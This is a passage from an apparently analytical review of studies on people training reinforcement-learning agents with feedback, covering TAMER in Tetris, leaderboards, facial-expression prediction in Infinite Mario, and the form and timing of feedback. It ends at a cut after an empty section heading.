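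The t values can be roughly estimated from the p values. In the same table, a one-tailed p of 0.25 corresponds to a t value of about 0.68, so the true t values must have been close to that. Both differences are then a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of the performance display would run from about 700 lines worse to about 1,300 lines better, and for the uncertainty display from about 1,100 worse to 500 better. If the true effect of the performance display is as large as the one observed, an experiment would need about 250 trainers per group for an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-tailed test.

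Li and colleagues point out that the uncertainty group's average was below the others throughout training, and the performance group's was above. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same agents contribute to every point on the curve, so a group that happened to get a few weak trainers would stay behind. The researchers also carried an agent's final score forward into all later averages when its trainer stopped.

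The experiment is therefore good evidence that a graph can increase the amount of feedback, but it provides only weak evidence about the quality of the resulting agents. Much more feedback can still fail to produce a clear improvement, since the uncertainty group's agents received nearly five times as many key presses as the control group's and showed no sign of a benefit.

### Which boards received feedback

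To find out why the uncertainty group's agents scored lowest, Li and colleagues compared the boards on which the groups gave feedback. They used principal component analysis, which replaces many features with a few weighted combinations that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first combination, which accounted for 45% of the variation, reflected the height of the stack and the number of holes. The second, which accounted for 9.5%, reflected the stack's shape, which ranged from an "n" (middle columns higher than the outer ones) to a "u" (outer columns higher).

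The researchers plotted every board by height and shape and coloured the ones that had received feedback. In the first 300 steps, the plots for the three groups looked alike. After that, the performance group gave feedback mostly on boards with a fairly level surface, while the uncertainty group gave it on a much wider range of shapes, including many "n" shapes. Some trainers in the uncertainty group gave more concentrated feedback, and their agents performed better.

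The conference paper argues from intuition that feedback on "n" shapes would not help the agent learn. Statistical theory gives no general reason to expect this, because wider coverage normally makes a reward model more reliable. But wider coverage can hurt an agent whose predictor is too simple. A weighted sum may have to fit level boards less well to fit strange ones, much as the weight for holes became a poor compromise when misbehaving agents made too many kinds of bad placement.

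The plots also don't show whether the feedback caused the low scores. An agent that plays badly gives its trainer more oddly shaped stacks to judge, while the trainer of a good agent sees mostly level boards. This could explain why concentrated feedback went with better agents. Li and colleagues answer part of this objection by noting that the groups began to differ while the agents were still learning and should have been playing similarly. But they don't measure numerically how widely the feedback was spread. They drew the coloured points on top of the black ones, so a group that gives more feedback will colour a wider area even if it chooses its boards in the same way.

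### A simulation of distracted trainers

Li and colleagues suspected that the graph had distracted the uncertainty group. A trainer who has no opinion about a placement would normally give no feedback, but if she can see the bar, she might press a key just to make it go down. In the journal article, they test this idea with a simulation. The simulated trainer gives the right feedback for placements it rates as good or bad. For a neutral placement, it presses a random key with probability ε and otherwise does nothing.

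The researchers took the recorded sessions of the 16 control trainers and treated every step without feedback as neutral. They added random rewards and punishments to these steps with probability ε, then trained a new TAMER agent on the altered record. They did this ten times per trainer for each of six values of ε between 0.1 and 0.5, training 960 agents in total.

As ε rose, both the uncertainty measure and the final score generally fell. At ε = 0.25, both were very close to the uncertainty group's overall averages. Over time, however, the simulated uncertainty at ε = 0.25 was about right for the first 400 steps and then too high. At ε = 0.5, it was too low at first but fitted the later steps better. Li and colleagues conclude that the trainers may have become more distracted after the agents stopped improving, and that random presses at that stage barely lowered the final score further.

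The simulation shows that random key presses could have produced the uncertainty group's results, but it is weaker evidence that they did. The researchers chose the value of ε that fitted best, and the score they fitted it to is not reliably different from the control group's. The fit to the uncertainty measure can't distinguish careless from careful feedback, because any key press lowers that measure equally.

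The model also assumes that silence means indifference. Control trainers may have stayed silent because they approved of a placement, as Cobot's satisfied users probably did. If so, half of the added presses punished good play. A real trainer who wanted to give feedback more readily could have pressed the positive key for such placements. She could also have seen a mistake take effect and corrected it, which the altered recordings did not allow. Both differences suggest the simulation may exaggerate the harm done by a given number of extra presses. But it also leaves out the uncertainty group's longer training, because it adds feedback only to steps that control trainers had watched.

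### Why random rewards harm the agent

Random rewards and punishments don't cancel out in TAMER, because its learning rule moves the agent's prediction towards +1 or −1 with each key press, whatever the trainer's reason for pressing.

In the earlier Tetris example, one punishment had changed the weight for holes to −0.26, while the weight for the height of the tallest column was −0.20. The agent had learned to raise that column by two (predicted reward −0.40) rather than make two holes (−0.52). Suppose its next placement makes one hole without changing the height, and the trainer has no opinion of it. The predicted reward is −0.26, so if she presses the positive key, the error is 1.26 and, with α = 0.1, the weight for holes becomes −0.13. Two holes now have a predicted reward of −0.27, so the agent would go back to making them. If she presses the negative key instead, the error is only −0.74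 and the weight becomes −0.33.

A random press therefore reverses the lesson half the time. The average of the two possible weights is −0.23, which is closer to zero than the original −0.26 because the key that contradicts the prediction produces the larger error, so repeated random presses gradually make the agent forget what it has learned.

Random presses can change how the agent ranks placements because they don't shrink every weight in the same proportion. They most shrink the weights of features that change often in the placements the trainer feels neutral about. They also add random error that more training does not remove. For example, suppose a single feature changes by 1 at every step and the trainer always wants to punish it. If two in five of her presses are random, the average reward is −0.6 instead of −1, so the weight settles around −0.6. A single reward has a standard deviation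 of 0.8, and the step size of 0.1 corresponds to an average over 19 rewards, so the weight keeps varying around −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8 / √19 = 0.18. Without the random presses, it would settle at −1 and stay there. Errors of this size matter most when two placements are nearly equal.

### Did the trainers improve what the graph measured?

Li and colleagues sum up their results with a saying from management research, "you get what you measure". When people see a measure of their work, they tend to improve that number and neglect goals it leaves out. Programmers whose manager counts lines of code, for example, may write longer programs than necessary. By this account, trainers who saw the number of lines the agent cleared tried to raise it, and trainers who saw an uncertainty bar tried to lower it. The researchers believe they were the first to find evidence of this in people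 training agents, but say more work is needed to learn how widely it applies.

The evidence for the saying is uneven. Uncertainty fell in the group that saw it, but any increase in feedback would have lowered it. A stronger test would compare the two display groups after the same number of judged steps. If uncertainty were still lower in the group that saw it, the bar must have influenced which boards its members chose. If the saying is true, the performance group should have had higher scores. Its scores did increase, but this may be due to chance.

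The pattern, if it is real, could also have another explanation. The uncertainty group may have been trying to teach the agent well but relying on a poor measure of its uncertainty. Trainers who believe that a high bar marks a board where the agent needs help will reasonably concentrate on such boards. Their judgements could all be correct, and the agent could still learn little from them or be pushed into a bad compromise. A better uncertainty measure would solve that problem, but it would not stop trainers from pressing keys at random to lower the bar. Knox and colleagues proposed a test for misbehaving agents that replaces the human rewards with those of one fixed rule, and this test could separate these explanations.

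How quickly the graphs responded may also have mattered. Each key press made an uncertainty bar drop at once, which could encourage pressing for its own sake. The performance bars did not respond immediately. Testing an uncertainty graph that changed only once per game would show how much of the extra feedback came from the immediate response.

The performance display may have helped by making the goal clear. The instructions asked people to train an agent "to play Tetris" without saying that it would be scored by the number of lines cleared. The performance group could read this on the axis, but people in the other groups may have had different ideas of good play, such as building a neat stack or clearing several rows at once. Telling everyone the scoring rule beforehand would remove this difference between the groups.

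A questionnaire about the trainers' personalities does not help much in choosing between these accounts. Li and colleagues expected competitive people to respond most to the performance display, empathetic people to respond most to the uncertainty display, and both to train better agents as a result. Among the 38 people who answered, competitiveness was not significantly related to anything the researchers measured. In the performance group, more empathetic trainers judged more time steps (correlation 0.63, p = 0.016), and in the uncertainty group, more empathetic trainers trained worse agents (correlation −0.73, p = 0.004).

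The people who cared most about the agent's apparent uncertainty did not give significantly more feedback than others in their group. We would expect them to have given more if the second result occurred because they were also the most distracted by the uncertainty. The researchers also calculated 24 correlations, so one or two would probably be significant by chance, and each group had only about a dozen people.

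### Later work on displays

At the end of the conference paper, Li and colleagues say they plan to try other uncertainty measures and to let the learning algorithm use the agent's uncertainty. An agent can also act on its uncertainty without showing it in a graph. The journal article cites an earlier method by Chernova and Veloso in which the agent asks a person for a demonstration when it is not confident about what to do. Robots have also used gaze to show people when they are unsure.

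The same researchers soon used the performance display again in an experiment with 85 people on Facebook, described in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014). Some participants saw no graph, some saw only the graph of lines cleared, and others saw the graph and a leaderboard. The short paper concentrates on the leaderboards and does not report a separate test of the performance display against no display, so it leaves open whether the difference of 315 lines in the original experiment was real.

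*Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (2014), a longer report on the Facebook trainers, raises a different doubt about comparing agents by lines cleared. It suggests that some trainers were teaching a more complex behaviour, suited to another measure of success in the same game. In *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (2018), Li, Whiteson and colleagues found that agents whose trainers had responded to the leaderboards could do better under a score that a trainer might reasonably try to maximise. The leaderboards had displayed such a score as well as the agents' performance. This fits the idea that people train for the number they see. It also means that an agent can look worse on the researchers' measure because its trainer successfully taught it something else.

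## Experiments with leaderboards and facial expressions

A trainer who sees a graph of only her own agent's scores can't judge whether 300 lines a game is good. In the Facebook experiment with 85 people, Li and colleagues therefore also showed trainers each other's results, expecting competition to keep people training for longer. They later tried the idea on 561 visitors to a science museum. They also tried to predict from videos of the visitors' faces whether each key press was positive or negative, and trained agents on the predictions.

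### Leaderboards on Facebook

The trainers taught TAMER agents through a Facebook app. The control group saw only the game, and the performance group also saw a graph of lines cleared. The passive social group saw the graph and a leaderboard that compared each trainer's agent with those of their Facebook friends and all other users. The active social group saw the same things and also received Facebook notifications about their agents' standing while they were away from the app.

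Li and colleagues published the results as plots, which support this ranking:

| Condition | Time steps trained | Time steps with feedback | Lines cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Fewer than either leaderboard group | Fewer than either leaderboard group | Lower than the leaderboard groups |
| Performance | Fewer than either leaderboard group | Fewer than either leaderboard group | Lower than the leaderboard groups |
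| Passive social | More than control and performance | More than control and performance | Higher than control and performance |
| Active social | Higher mean than passive social, lower median | More than passive social | No higher than passive social |

The leaderboard's effects on training time and feedback were significant in a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the trainers' ranks instead of their averages, so a few extreme cases can't determine the result. The short paper gives no such test for the agents' scores. Its score plot ends at 800 lines per game, so even the best group apparently averaged less than the control group's 926.5 lines in the earlier experiment with displays. With about 20 people per group, averages can vary that much from one experiment to the next.

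Trainers' persistence varied so much that the plot of training time has an axis from 10 to 100,000 steps. This variation helps explain how the messages could raise the mean and lower the median. They may have brought a few people back for very long sessions without making the typical trainer stay longer. For example, suppose five people train for 400, 700, 1,000, 1,300 and 1,600 steps, and five others for 300, 500, 700, 1,500 and 12,000. The second group has a higher mean (3,000 against 1,000) but a lower median (700 against 1,000).

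To see whether trainers paid attention to the leaderboard, Li and colleagues counted how often each trainer moved the mouse over its tabs. More than half moved the mouse there at least once. The number of times they did so correlated with the number of steps trained (0.60 in the passive group, 0.89 in the active group) and with the agent's final score (0.72 and 0.67). These correlations are weak evidence that the leaderboard caused the longer training, because people who train longer have more chances to touch the tabs, and people whose agents are winning have more reason to look. The number of messages a trainer received correlated with the number of steps she judged (0.41, p = 0.04) but not reliably with the number she trained (0.18, p = 0.39).

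### Did the messages improve the agents?

The publications on these trainers differ on whether the messages improved the agents' learning. In their first paper, Li and colleagues reported that the messages lengthened training but, to their surprise, did not further improve the agents. *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* repeats that result and suggests that it may be because some trainers taught a more complex behaviour. In 2018, however, Li and colleagues concluded that the messages did improve the agents' learning.

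The study still had 85 participants. The main addition in 2018 is an analysis using a second score that a trainer might sensibly try to maximise. The messages kept people training the agent towards behaviour that scored higher on this measure.

Tetris agents can rank differently by points than by lines cleared. In Nintendo's 1989 version, at the lowest level, clearing one row earns 40 points and clearing four at once earns 1,200. An agent that clears 400 rows one at a time gets 16,000 points, while an agent that clears 200 rows in fours gets 60,000. To clear four rows at once, an agent has to keep a deep well open for the long piece, which makes the stack taller and the game riskier. A trainer who rewards deep wells may therefore understand the game well and be teaching this strategy. The Facebook trainers may have had this scoring rule in mind, but that is a guess.

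The data on lines cleared support the 2014 conclusion that the messages brought no demonstrated gain, although a modest gain could easily go undetected in groups this small. The 2018 conclusion about the second score is plausible but less secure, because the researchers looked for an explanation after the first measure had shown no clear gain, and each added measure raises the odds that one will favour the messages by chance. A new experiment could settle the question by choosing one score in advance and telling every trainer what it is.

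### Infinite Mario at a science museum

*A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) describes an experiment with visitors to NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam. The 209 adults and 352 children were aged 6 to 72. Up to four people at a time, usually relatives or friends, each trained their own agent in the same room. They sat at separate tables, facing away from one another, with a camera on each screen. They had 15 minutes but could leave earlier. Nobody practised first, because the researchers feared people would tire of showing emotions.

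The game was Infinite Mario, a research version of *Super Mario Bros*. The agent controls a character who runs to the right through a landscape of walls, pits and monsters. At each time step it chooses a direction (left, right or neither), whether to jump and whether to sprint, which makes 12 combinations. It scores as follows:

- finishing a level: +100
- killing a monster or taking a coin: +1
- dying: −10
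- each time step: −0.01

The Mario screen is a grid of 16 × 21 tiles, each of 14 possible kinds, which is far too much to learn from in a quarter of an hour. The agent therefore uses only the 8 × 8 tiles around Mario and picks the two most important objects there, ranking pits first, then monsters and useful items, then blocks. Its inputs are each object's type and distance, Mario's speed, and whether he is next to a wall. The agent predicts human reward with a model tree instead of the single weighted sum used for Tetris. The tree sorts situations into branches and fits a separate weighted sum to each, so the agent can learn to value jumping near a pit without valuing it everywhere.

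Li and colleagues report in their article on facial feedback that the first author trained agents on the easiest level before the study. Averaged over ten runs, these agents reached 120 points after 12 attempts. A standard reinforcement learning program needed about 500 attempts for a similar score. A more elaborate program needed about 50 and reached a nearly optimal 149 points after 300. Museum visitors did not know the system as well as its designer did, so this result shows what the agent could learn from a good trainer but is weak evidence of what it could learn from an ordinary one.

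The experiment varied two things independently, making four conditions. Some visitors saw a leaderboard with the first name, rank and latest score of everyone training in the room. The researchers used the latest score so that people would move up and down more. They also varied whether visitors were told that their happy and sad expressions would train the agent along with their key presses, but the agents learned only from the key presses. Every visitor, including those in the control group, saw the graph of their own agent's scores, so the study tests what a leaderboard adds to that graph.

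Li and colleagues excluded 63 people. Five lacked parental consent, three had never played the game, one lost the internet connection and one left after five minutes. The other 53 had not fully understood the instructions, had got stuck and alternated rewards and punishments at random, or had interrupted their relatives. That left 109 people in the control group, 100 with the expression instruction, 135 with the leaderboard and 154 with both. Removing people who pressed keys at random is reasonable in a study of faces, but it leaves out some of the bad feedback that a public system would receive. The exclusions also make the groups harder to compare if the leaderboard or the instruction made people more likely to get stuck.

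### Feedback and scores at the museum

The facial analysis used 207,097 key presses, more than 400 per trainer. In the 2015 plots, the mean and median numbers of judged time steps are below 500 in every group. The mean and median scores are below 60 points, so the typical agent did not reliably finish even the first level.

The differences between the groups were small. The table gives the p values from the 2015 paper. It also gives the approximate chance that a randomly chosen trainer from the first group beats one from the second, calculated from the p values and the final group sizes. A chance of 50% would mean no difference.

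| Comparison | More feedback | Higher agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard against control | 56% (p = 0.05) | 52% (p = 0.30) |
| Leaderboard and expressions against expressions only | 54% (p = 0.15) | 53% (p = 0.21) |
| Control against expressions only | Similar | 53% (p = 0.21) |
| Leaderboard against leaderboard and expressions | Similar | 52% (p = 0.28) |

The reported effect sizes are consistent with one-tailed tests, so a two-tailed test would raise the lowest p-value from 0.05 to about 0.10. In their later article, Li and colleagues call the leaderboard groups' extra feedback in the first 1,000 steps a non-significant trend. All four groups gave less feedback later in training, as trainers did in earlier studies.

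A second analysis looks more favourable. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (*Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, 2016) found that competition significantly improved the agents (p = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most (p = 0.01). Their analysis of variance estimated the effects of several factors together. According to the later article, one factor was the highest level an agent usually reached in offline tests. Finishing a level is worth 100 points, so the scores form three separate clusters. Accounting for the level removes most of this variation and makes small differences easier to detect.

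But the level reached is part of the result, and competition may have influenced it. Suppose three agents trained without a leaderboard score 0, 100 and 140. The first fails the level and the other two pass, so the averages are 0 among the failures and 120 among the passes. If competition distracts the middle trainer and her agent scores 20 and fails, the averages rise to 10 and 140, although one agent got worse and none improved. Nothing indicates that this happened at the museum, but the simpler comparison of final scores is safer, and it showed no reliable benefit.

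### Predicting reward from the trainer's face

If a trainer's face shows what she thinks of the agent's last move, the agent could keep learning from a camera after she stops pressing keys, without extra effort from her. Li and colleagues tested part of this idea with the 498 museum recordings. They excluded 31 people whose faces were covered, or who talked or chewed gum, and tracked 512 points on the remaining faces through about 130 hours of video.

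Groups told to use facial expressions moved their faces more, especially around the mouth. The leaderboard increased movement across almost the whole face and may have had the larger effect. Both the instruction and the leaderboard gave a computer more facial movement to analyze.

To predict whether a trainer had pressed the positive or the negative key, the researchers used the video from one second before each press to one second after it. They aligned every image to an average face so that head position and face shape mattered less. A convolutional network, a kind of neural network suited to images, turned each frame into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, classified the clip from these lists. They trained the model on four fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, then rotated the groups, so the model was always tested on people it had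 not been trained on.

| Condition | Correct on positive | Correct on negative | Correct overall | Predictions worth one correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 69% | 66% | 9.8 |
| Expressions | 65% | 73% | 70% | 6.3 |
| Leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% | 4.7 |
| Leaderboard and expressions | 79% | 75% | 78% | 3.2 |

Random guessing was right about half the time. The last column applies the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule from the theory of random errors. By that rule, replacing one correct key press would take almost ten predictions from an uninstructed trainer's face. The real number could be higher, because errors in reading faces probably follow patterns. For example, a trainer who frowns when she concentrates would punish the agent whenever the game became difficult.

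The model's task was also easier than the one that motivated the study. It only had to choose between approval and disapproval at moments when the trainer had already pressed a key. To replace missing key presses, it would also have to detect when she had no opinion and identify which of Mario's moves her expression referred to. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to find out whether facial expressions are useful when nobody presses a key.

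### Agents trained on the predictions

Li and colleagues did not let an agent learn from faces live, since people smile for many reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. They replayed the recorded sessions instead. For each trainer, they kept the same situations and actions but changed the feedback in four ways:

- the original key presses, with their strengths
- the same presses reduced to positive or negative
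- the model's prediction from the face, also positive or negative
- a random choice between positive and negative

The researchers saved the agent every 200 steps, up to step 2,800, and tested each copy in 20 games. In the first three conditions of the table above, the agents trained on faces did only slightly better than those trained on random feedback. In the group with both the leaderboard and the expression instruction, the agents trained on faces scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 for agents that learned from the correct positive and negative signals.

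These scores are low. If Mario eventually dies in every game, and coins, monsters and time are ignored, an average of 10 means finishing one level in 20% of games (0.2 × 100 − 10), and an average of 20 means finishing one in 30%. The agent therefore learned something from the best group's facial expressions, but it still died early in most games.

The replay also showed that the strength of feedback matters. With all four kinds of feedback, scores rose quickly and then fell. The researchers had noticed that trainers first taught Mario to run right, which finishes the level, and later tried to teach him extras such as picking up mushrooms, which earn no points. To learn these, he had to stop or turn back, which meant unlearning some of his running. Agents given the original key presses recovered from the drop, but agents given only positive and negative signals did not, even when every signal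 was correct. Li and colleagues suggest predicting the strength of feedback as well as its direction, but they had not tested this.

Like some of the Facebook trainers, the museum visitors had apparently begun to teach the agent something that the score did not measure. The score fell partly because the agent learned from their feedback.

As with the altered recordings of Tetris trainers, nobody could correct an agent's mistakes during these replays. The recorded moves also came from an agent learning from real key presses, so an agent trained on facial expressions never encountered the consequences of its own mistakes. In a live session, it might get stuck in situations that a better agent avoids.

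### What short sessions with volunteers can show

*Deep TAMER* (2017) gives TAMER a deep neural network as its reward predictor. Nine people used it to train agents to play the Atari game Bowling in fifteen minutes, and most of the agents played better than their trainers. The length of the session alone therefore can't explain why the Mario agents were weak. The task, the learning method and the trainers' changing goals may all have contributed.

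However, the museum study's fixed sessions made it a poor test of engagement. The clearest effect of the Facebook leaderboard was that people trained for longer, but almost nobody at the museum could do so. Competition could only make them press keys more often within the same 15 minutes. The museum study also could not show whether a leaderboard still motivates people once it is no longer new. The Facebook study is more informative on both points, but it had only about a sixth as many participants.

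The museum's large sample also provides less statistical power than its size suggests. A comparison of 109 control trainers with 135 leaderboard trainers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, so it could miss a smaller one. People in the same room may have influenced one another, and relatives may train similarly. If trainers came in groups of three and the correlation within a group were 0.2, the 498 people would provide about as much information as 356 unrelated ones. Trainers on the Facebook leaderboard can also affect one another, since one very persistent trainer can raise the target for everyone else.

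All of these people had volunteered, and museum visitors out with their families are probably more curious and patient than someone who has to correct a household robot after work. But they include far more children and people without technical training than participants in most laboratory studies.

### Objections to competition and filming

A leaderboard encourages people most when they have a chance of winning. Someone ranked far below her friends may decide that she is bad at training and give up. The museum study would not have detected this, because she would probably have stayed until the end anyway. If the finding that competition helped the best trainers most holds, it suggests that a leaderboard is a poor remedy for weak feedback. A leaderboard also gives trainers a reason to aim for whatever the ranking measures, even if they want the agent to do something else.

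Messages sent outside the app also take up people's time when they have chosen to do something else. If longer training does not produce a better agent, as the 2014 papers found for lines cleared, the added engagement benefits only the designer.

Filming raises other problems. The museum researchers obtained signed consent from every participant they analysed, and from a parent for anyone under 18. A home robot that learns from faces would also film visitors and children who had not agreed to train it. People who know that a frown counts as punishment may control their expressions around the robot. The museum researchers also falsely told some visitors that their faces were training the agent, although they debriefed everyone afterwards.

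Telling trainers to use facial expressions may have harmed some of their results. In the 2016 analysis, the instruction had a significant negative effect on agents trained by female participants, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008). The researchers had expected the extra task to distract people from the keys. Because they examined several combinations of age, sex and performance, this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

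The accuracy figures also weaken the main argument for using a camera, that it would save the trainer effort. The computer interpreted faces most accurately when people were competing and deliberately making expressions, and least accurately when they simply watched the game. An earlier system by Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton reduced the explicit feedback a person had to give, but Li and colleagues note that its developers tested it on only one user, who was well trained.

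## Studies of the form and timing of feedback

With a leaderboard or a camera, the trainer still watches an action and approves or disapproves of it. Researchers can instead let her recommend an action, correct one or compare two. They can also wait for her to volunteer feedback or interrupt her to ask for it. These choices affect how much the agent can learn from each piece of feedback, how likely the feedback is to be correct and how much effort it takes to give.

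### Rewards used as hints

In the computer game Sophie's Kitchen, people teach a virtual robot to bake a cake by using the mouse to give it positive or negative rewards. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that players used rewards to suggest future actions as well as to judge past ones.

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) reports that 15 of 18 players attached rewards to the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. She interpreted these rewards as hints that the robot should pick the object up. Players gave them even though they had been told that the robot understood only feedback.

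A hint of this kind can mislead the agent, which learns by Q-learning. This method estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation and credits a reward to the action just taken. If a player correctly suggests using the bowl next by rewarding it, the agent instead raises its estimate for the action it just took.

Players gave fewer object rewards in the last quarter of training than in the first. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, people change how they reward the agent as they work out how it learns. Rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, whereas feedback in the Tetris studies soon declined.

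Thomaz and Breazeal then added a separate way for players to give hints. A player could click on an object, and the agent would choose at random among the actions involving it. If five actions were possible and two involved the bowl, clicking the bowl would rule out the other three before the agent tried them. Rewards still determined what the agent learned from the action it chose.

With this channel, agents learned the task in fewer actions and attempts, failed less often and succeeded sooner. Thomaz found these benefits both when an expert trained 20 agents by a strict protocol and when ordinary players did the training.

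In a later online version, before acting, the agent also looked for one second at the object of each action whose estimated value was close to the highest. A long series of looks therefore signalled uncertainty about which action was best. At most five actions were possible at any time. Thomaz compared players who saw this gaze with players who had the same guidance channel but no gaze.

| Share of hints given | Without gaze | With gaze | One-tailed p |
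|---|---|---|---|
| With three or fewer actions to choose from | 85% | 79% | 0.015 |
| With three or more actions to choose from | 36% | 48% | 0.027 |

The two categories overlap because both include hints given with exactly three choices. Without this overlap, hints given with one or two choices fell from 64% to 52% of all hints, while those given with four or five rose from 15% to 21%. Players therefore gave a larger share of their hints when the agent needed help.

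Gaze may not fully explain the result, because the agent with gaze paused longer when it had more actions to look at, which gave players more time to click. The agent without gaze always paused for the same length of time. Comparing the agent with gaze to one that pauses equally long without gaze would separate the two effects. The result is about when people gave hints, so it doesn't show that gaze led to better agents.

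### Recommending actions instead of judging them

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared judging an agent's actions with recommending actions to it. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning helped an agent with the Mountain Car task. Ten agreed or disagreed with the agent's last action, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. The other ten recommended accelerating left or right, which the agent then did. Participants in both groups could also give no advice, and could stop when they thought the agent had learned the task or when they got tired.

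The researchers chose Mountain Car because they could check every piece of advice against its known solution, which is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. They explained this solution to all participants beforehand.

| Measure | Recommending compared with judging | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with advice | More than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with advice | Almost twice as high | 0.110 |
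| Share of advice that was correct | Almost twice as high | Below 0.001 |

Because the groups were small, Bignold and colleagues treated p values up to 0.1146 as significant. One of their questionnaire results has exactly this p value, which suggests that they chose the threshold after seeing the data. At the usual 5% level, the difference in the share of steps with advice is not significant, but the difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

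Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the people who judged actions can't have been right much more than half the time. Bignold and colleagues think the main reason was delay. Participants had about half a second per step, and a late answer applied to the next step.

A late recommendation usually does no harm in this task, because the car should keep accelerating in the same direction for many steps. A late judgement is a bigger problem, because the agent may already have taken a different action. Suppose an untrained agent chooses at random among three actions, one of which is right. If a trainer judges each action correctly but one step late, her judgement fits the new action only if both actions are right (1/9) or both are wrong (4/9), which happens 56% of the time.

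Recommenders made most of their errors near the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which supports this explanation. A better learning rule might therefore have removed much of the gap. Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agent divided each reward among recent steps according to the trainer's likely delay, whereas Bignold and colleagues' agent credited each reward to a single step.

People who judged actions gave positive feedback 66% of the time on average, and at least one person gave only positive feedback. The researchers think this happened because people respond more often to actions that seem correct. If so, silence often meant disapproval, but the agent treated it as no information.

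The recommenders may have stayed engaged because the agent obeyed them immediately. They rated its ability to follow advice more highly than the other group did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1146). Most people in both groups were content with the time they had spent.

The advantage may not carry over to harder tasks, because everyone in this experiment knew a simple rule for choosing the best action. In a task that people can judge but not perform, such as piloting a helicopter, they may have little advice to give. Bignold and colleagues also did not focus on how well the agents performed.

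### Effort and information per answer

A recommendation can be worth the extra effort if it rules out more possibilities than a judgement. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. An answer with probability p provides log₂(1/p) bits, so the expected information is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible answers.

Suppose a robot has to set a lever to one of eight positions and has no information about which one is right. It tries the fourth. The trainer can say whether this is right, say which way to move the lever, or name the correct position.

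| Form of answer | Possible answers | Expected information | Longest worthwhile time, if a judgement takes 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Right, wrong | 0.54 bits | 2 seconds |
| Direction | Right, too low, too high | 1.41 bits | 5 seconds |
| Recommendation | Any of the eight positions | 3 bits | 11 seconds |

The answer "wrong" rules out only one position, while "too low" rules out four. Naming the correct position rules out all the others, but it is a better use of time only if it takes less than about 11 seconds.

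Errors lower all these values. If the trainer's judgements are right 90% of the time, each provides 0.25 bits. If she recommends the right position 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random, each recommendation provides 1.28 bits. A recommendation could therefore take about five times as long as a judgement and still provide as much information per second.

The advantage of recommendations disappears as the agent learns. Once only two positions are plausible, a correct judgement and a correct recommendation each give one bit of information, so whichever is quicker to give is better. Recommendations therefore help most early in training. In Bignold and colleagues' experiment, participants could recommend only two actions, so a recommendation gave at most one bit and its main advantage was accuracy.

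*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) tested directional labels with simulated trainers. In a billiards game, cutting an agent's training time by about a third took 500 to 1,000 directional labels, or five times as many right-or-wrong labels. Teaching a four-legged robot to walk to a goal took 350 to 500 directional labels, or almost ten times as many right-or-wrong labels. The walking task took only 50 to 100 labels when they showed the best action, but in billiards such demonstrations did no better than directional labels.

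The simulated trainers answered every type of question without effort, so these ratios don't show how much human time directional labels would save. Schiavi and colleagues also gave 500 directional labels themselves, choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". They took less than 40 minutes, or under 5 seconds per label, about as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors took for a comparison. A robot trained with these labels in simulation then crossed real obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. But the people giving the labels had designed the system, and they did not time themselves giving the other types of feedback.

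*Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) extends TAMER by letting a trainer who punishes an action add which action would have been better, or in what situation the punished action would have been right. The agent learns from both examples and from the contrast between them. It learned faster than ordinary TAMER, especially early on, but the trainer was again a program, which needed no extra time to explain a punishment.

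### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

People can also teach by showing an agent what to do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as an example of the best behaviour and a correction as an improved version of something the agent has done. A person can correct a robot by pushing its arm into the right position or naming a better action. A correction implies a comparison, because the corrected behaviour is better than the original.

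Comparisons are less biased and more consistent than ratings, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A rating depends on what the trainer considers normal, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog. In a comparison, the researcher chooses the second behaviour and so has more control over the standard against which the first is judged.

To find out which form of feedback teaches more per minute, researchers need people to give several forms about the same task. In a study described in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022), each participant saw five reward functions, which specified what the agent should achieve, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. Because the researchers had chosen the reward functions, they could check how closely each answer matched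 the goal. The session was meant to take about 45 minutes, an average of less than a minute for each of the 50 answers.

This design is an imperfect comparison of effort. Participants gave all 25 demonstrations first, under time pressure, and then all 25 comparisons. By the time they reached the comparisons, they may have been more familiar with the reward functions or more tired. Giving half the participants the comparisons first would control for order. Participants also saw their current score during demonstrations. If demonstrations turned out less accurate, the time pressure could be responsible.

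Developers can also keep the form of feedback and reduce the effort per label. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) presents an interface that displays many situations at once on a simplified map. A person labels whole areas of the map instead of comparing situations one pair at a time. On some simple simulated robotics tasks, this produced much better agents for the same human labelling time. The method depends on the map placing situations close together only if they deserve similar labels. Otherwise, one careless selection could mislabel many situations in the same way.

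### Feedback on request and feedback volunteered

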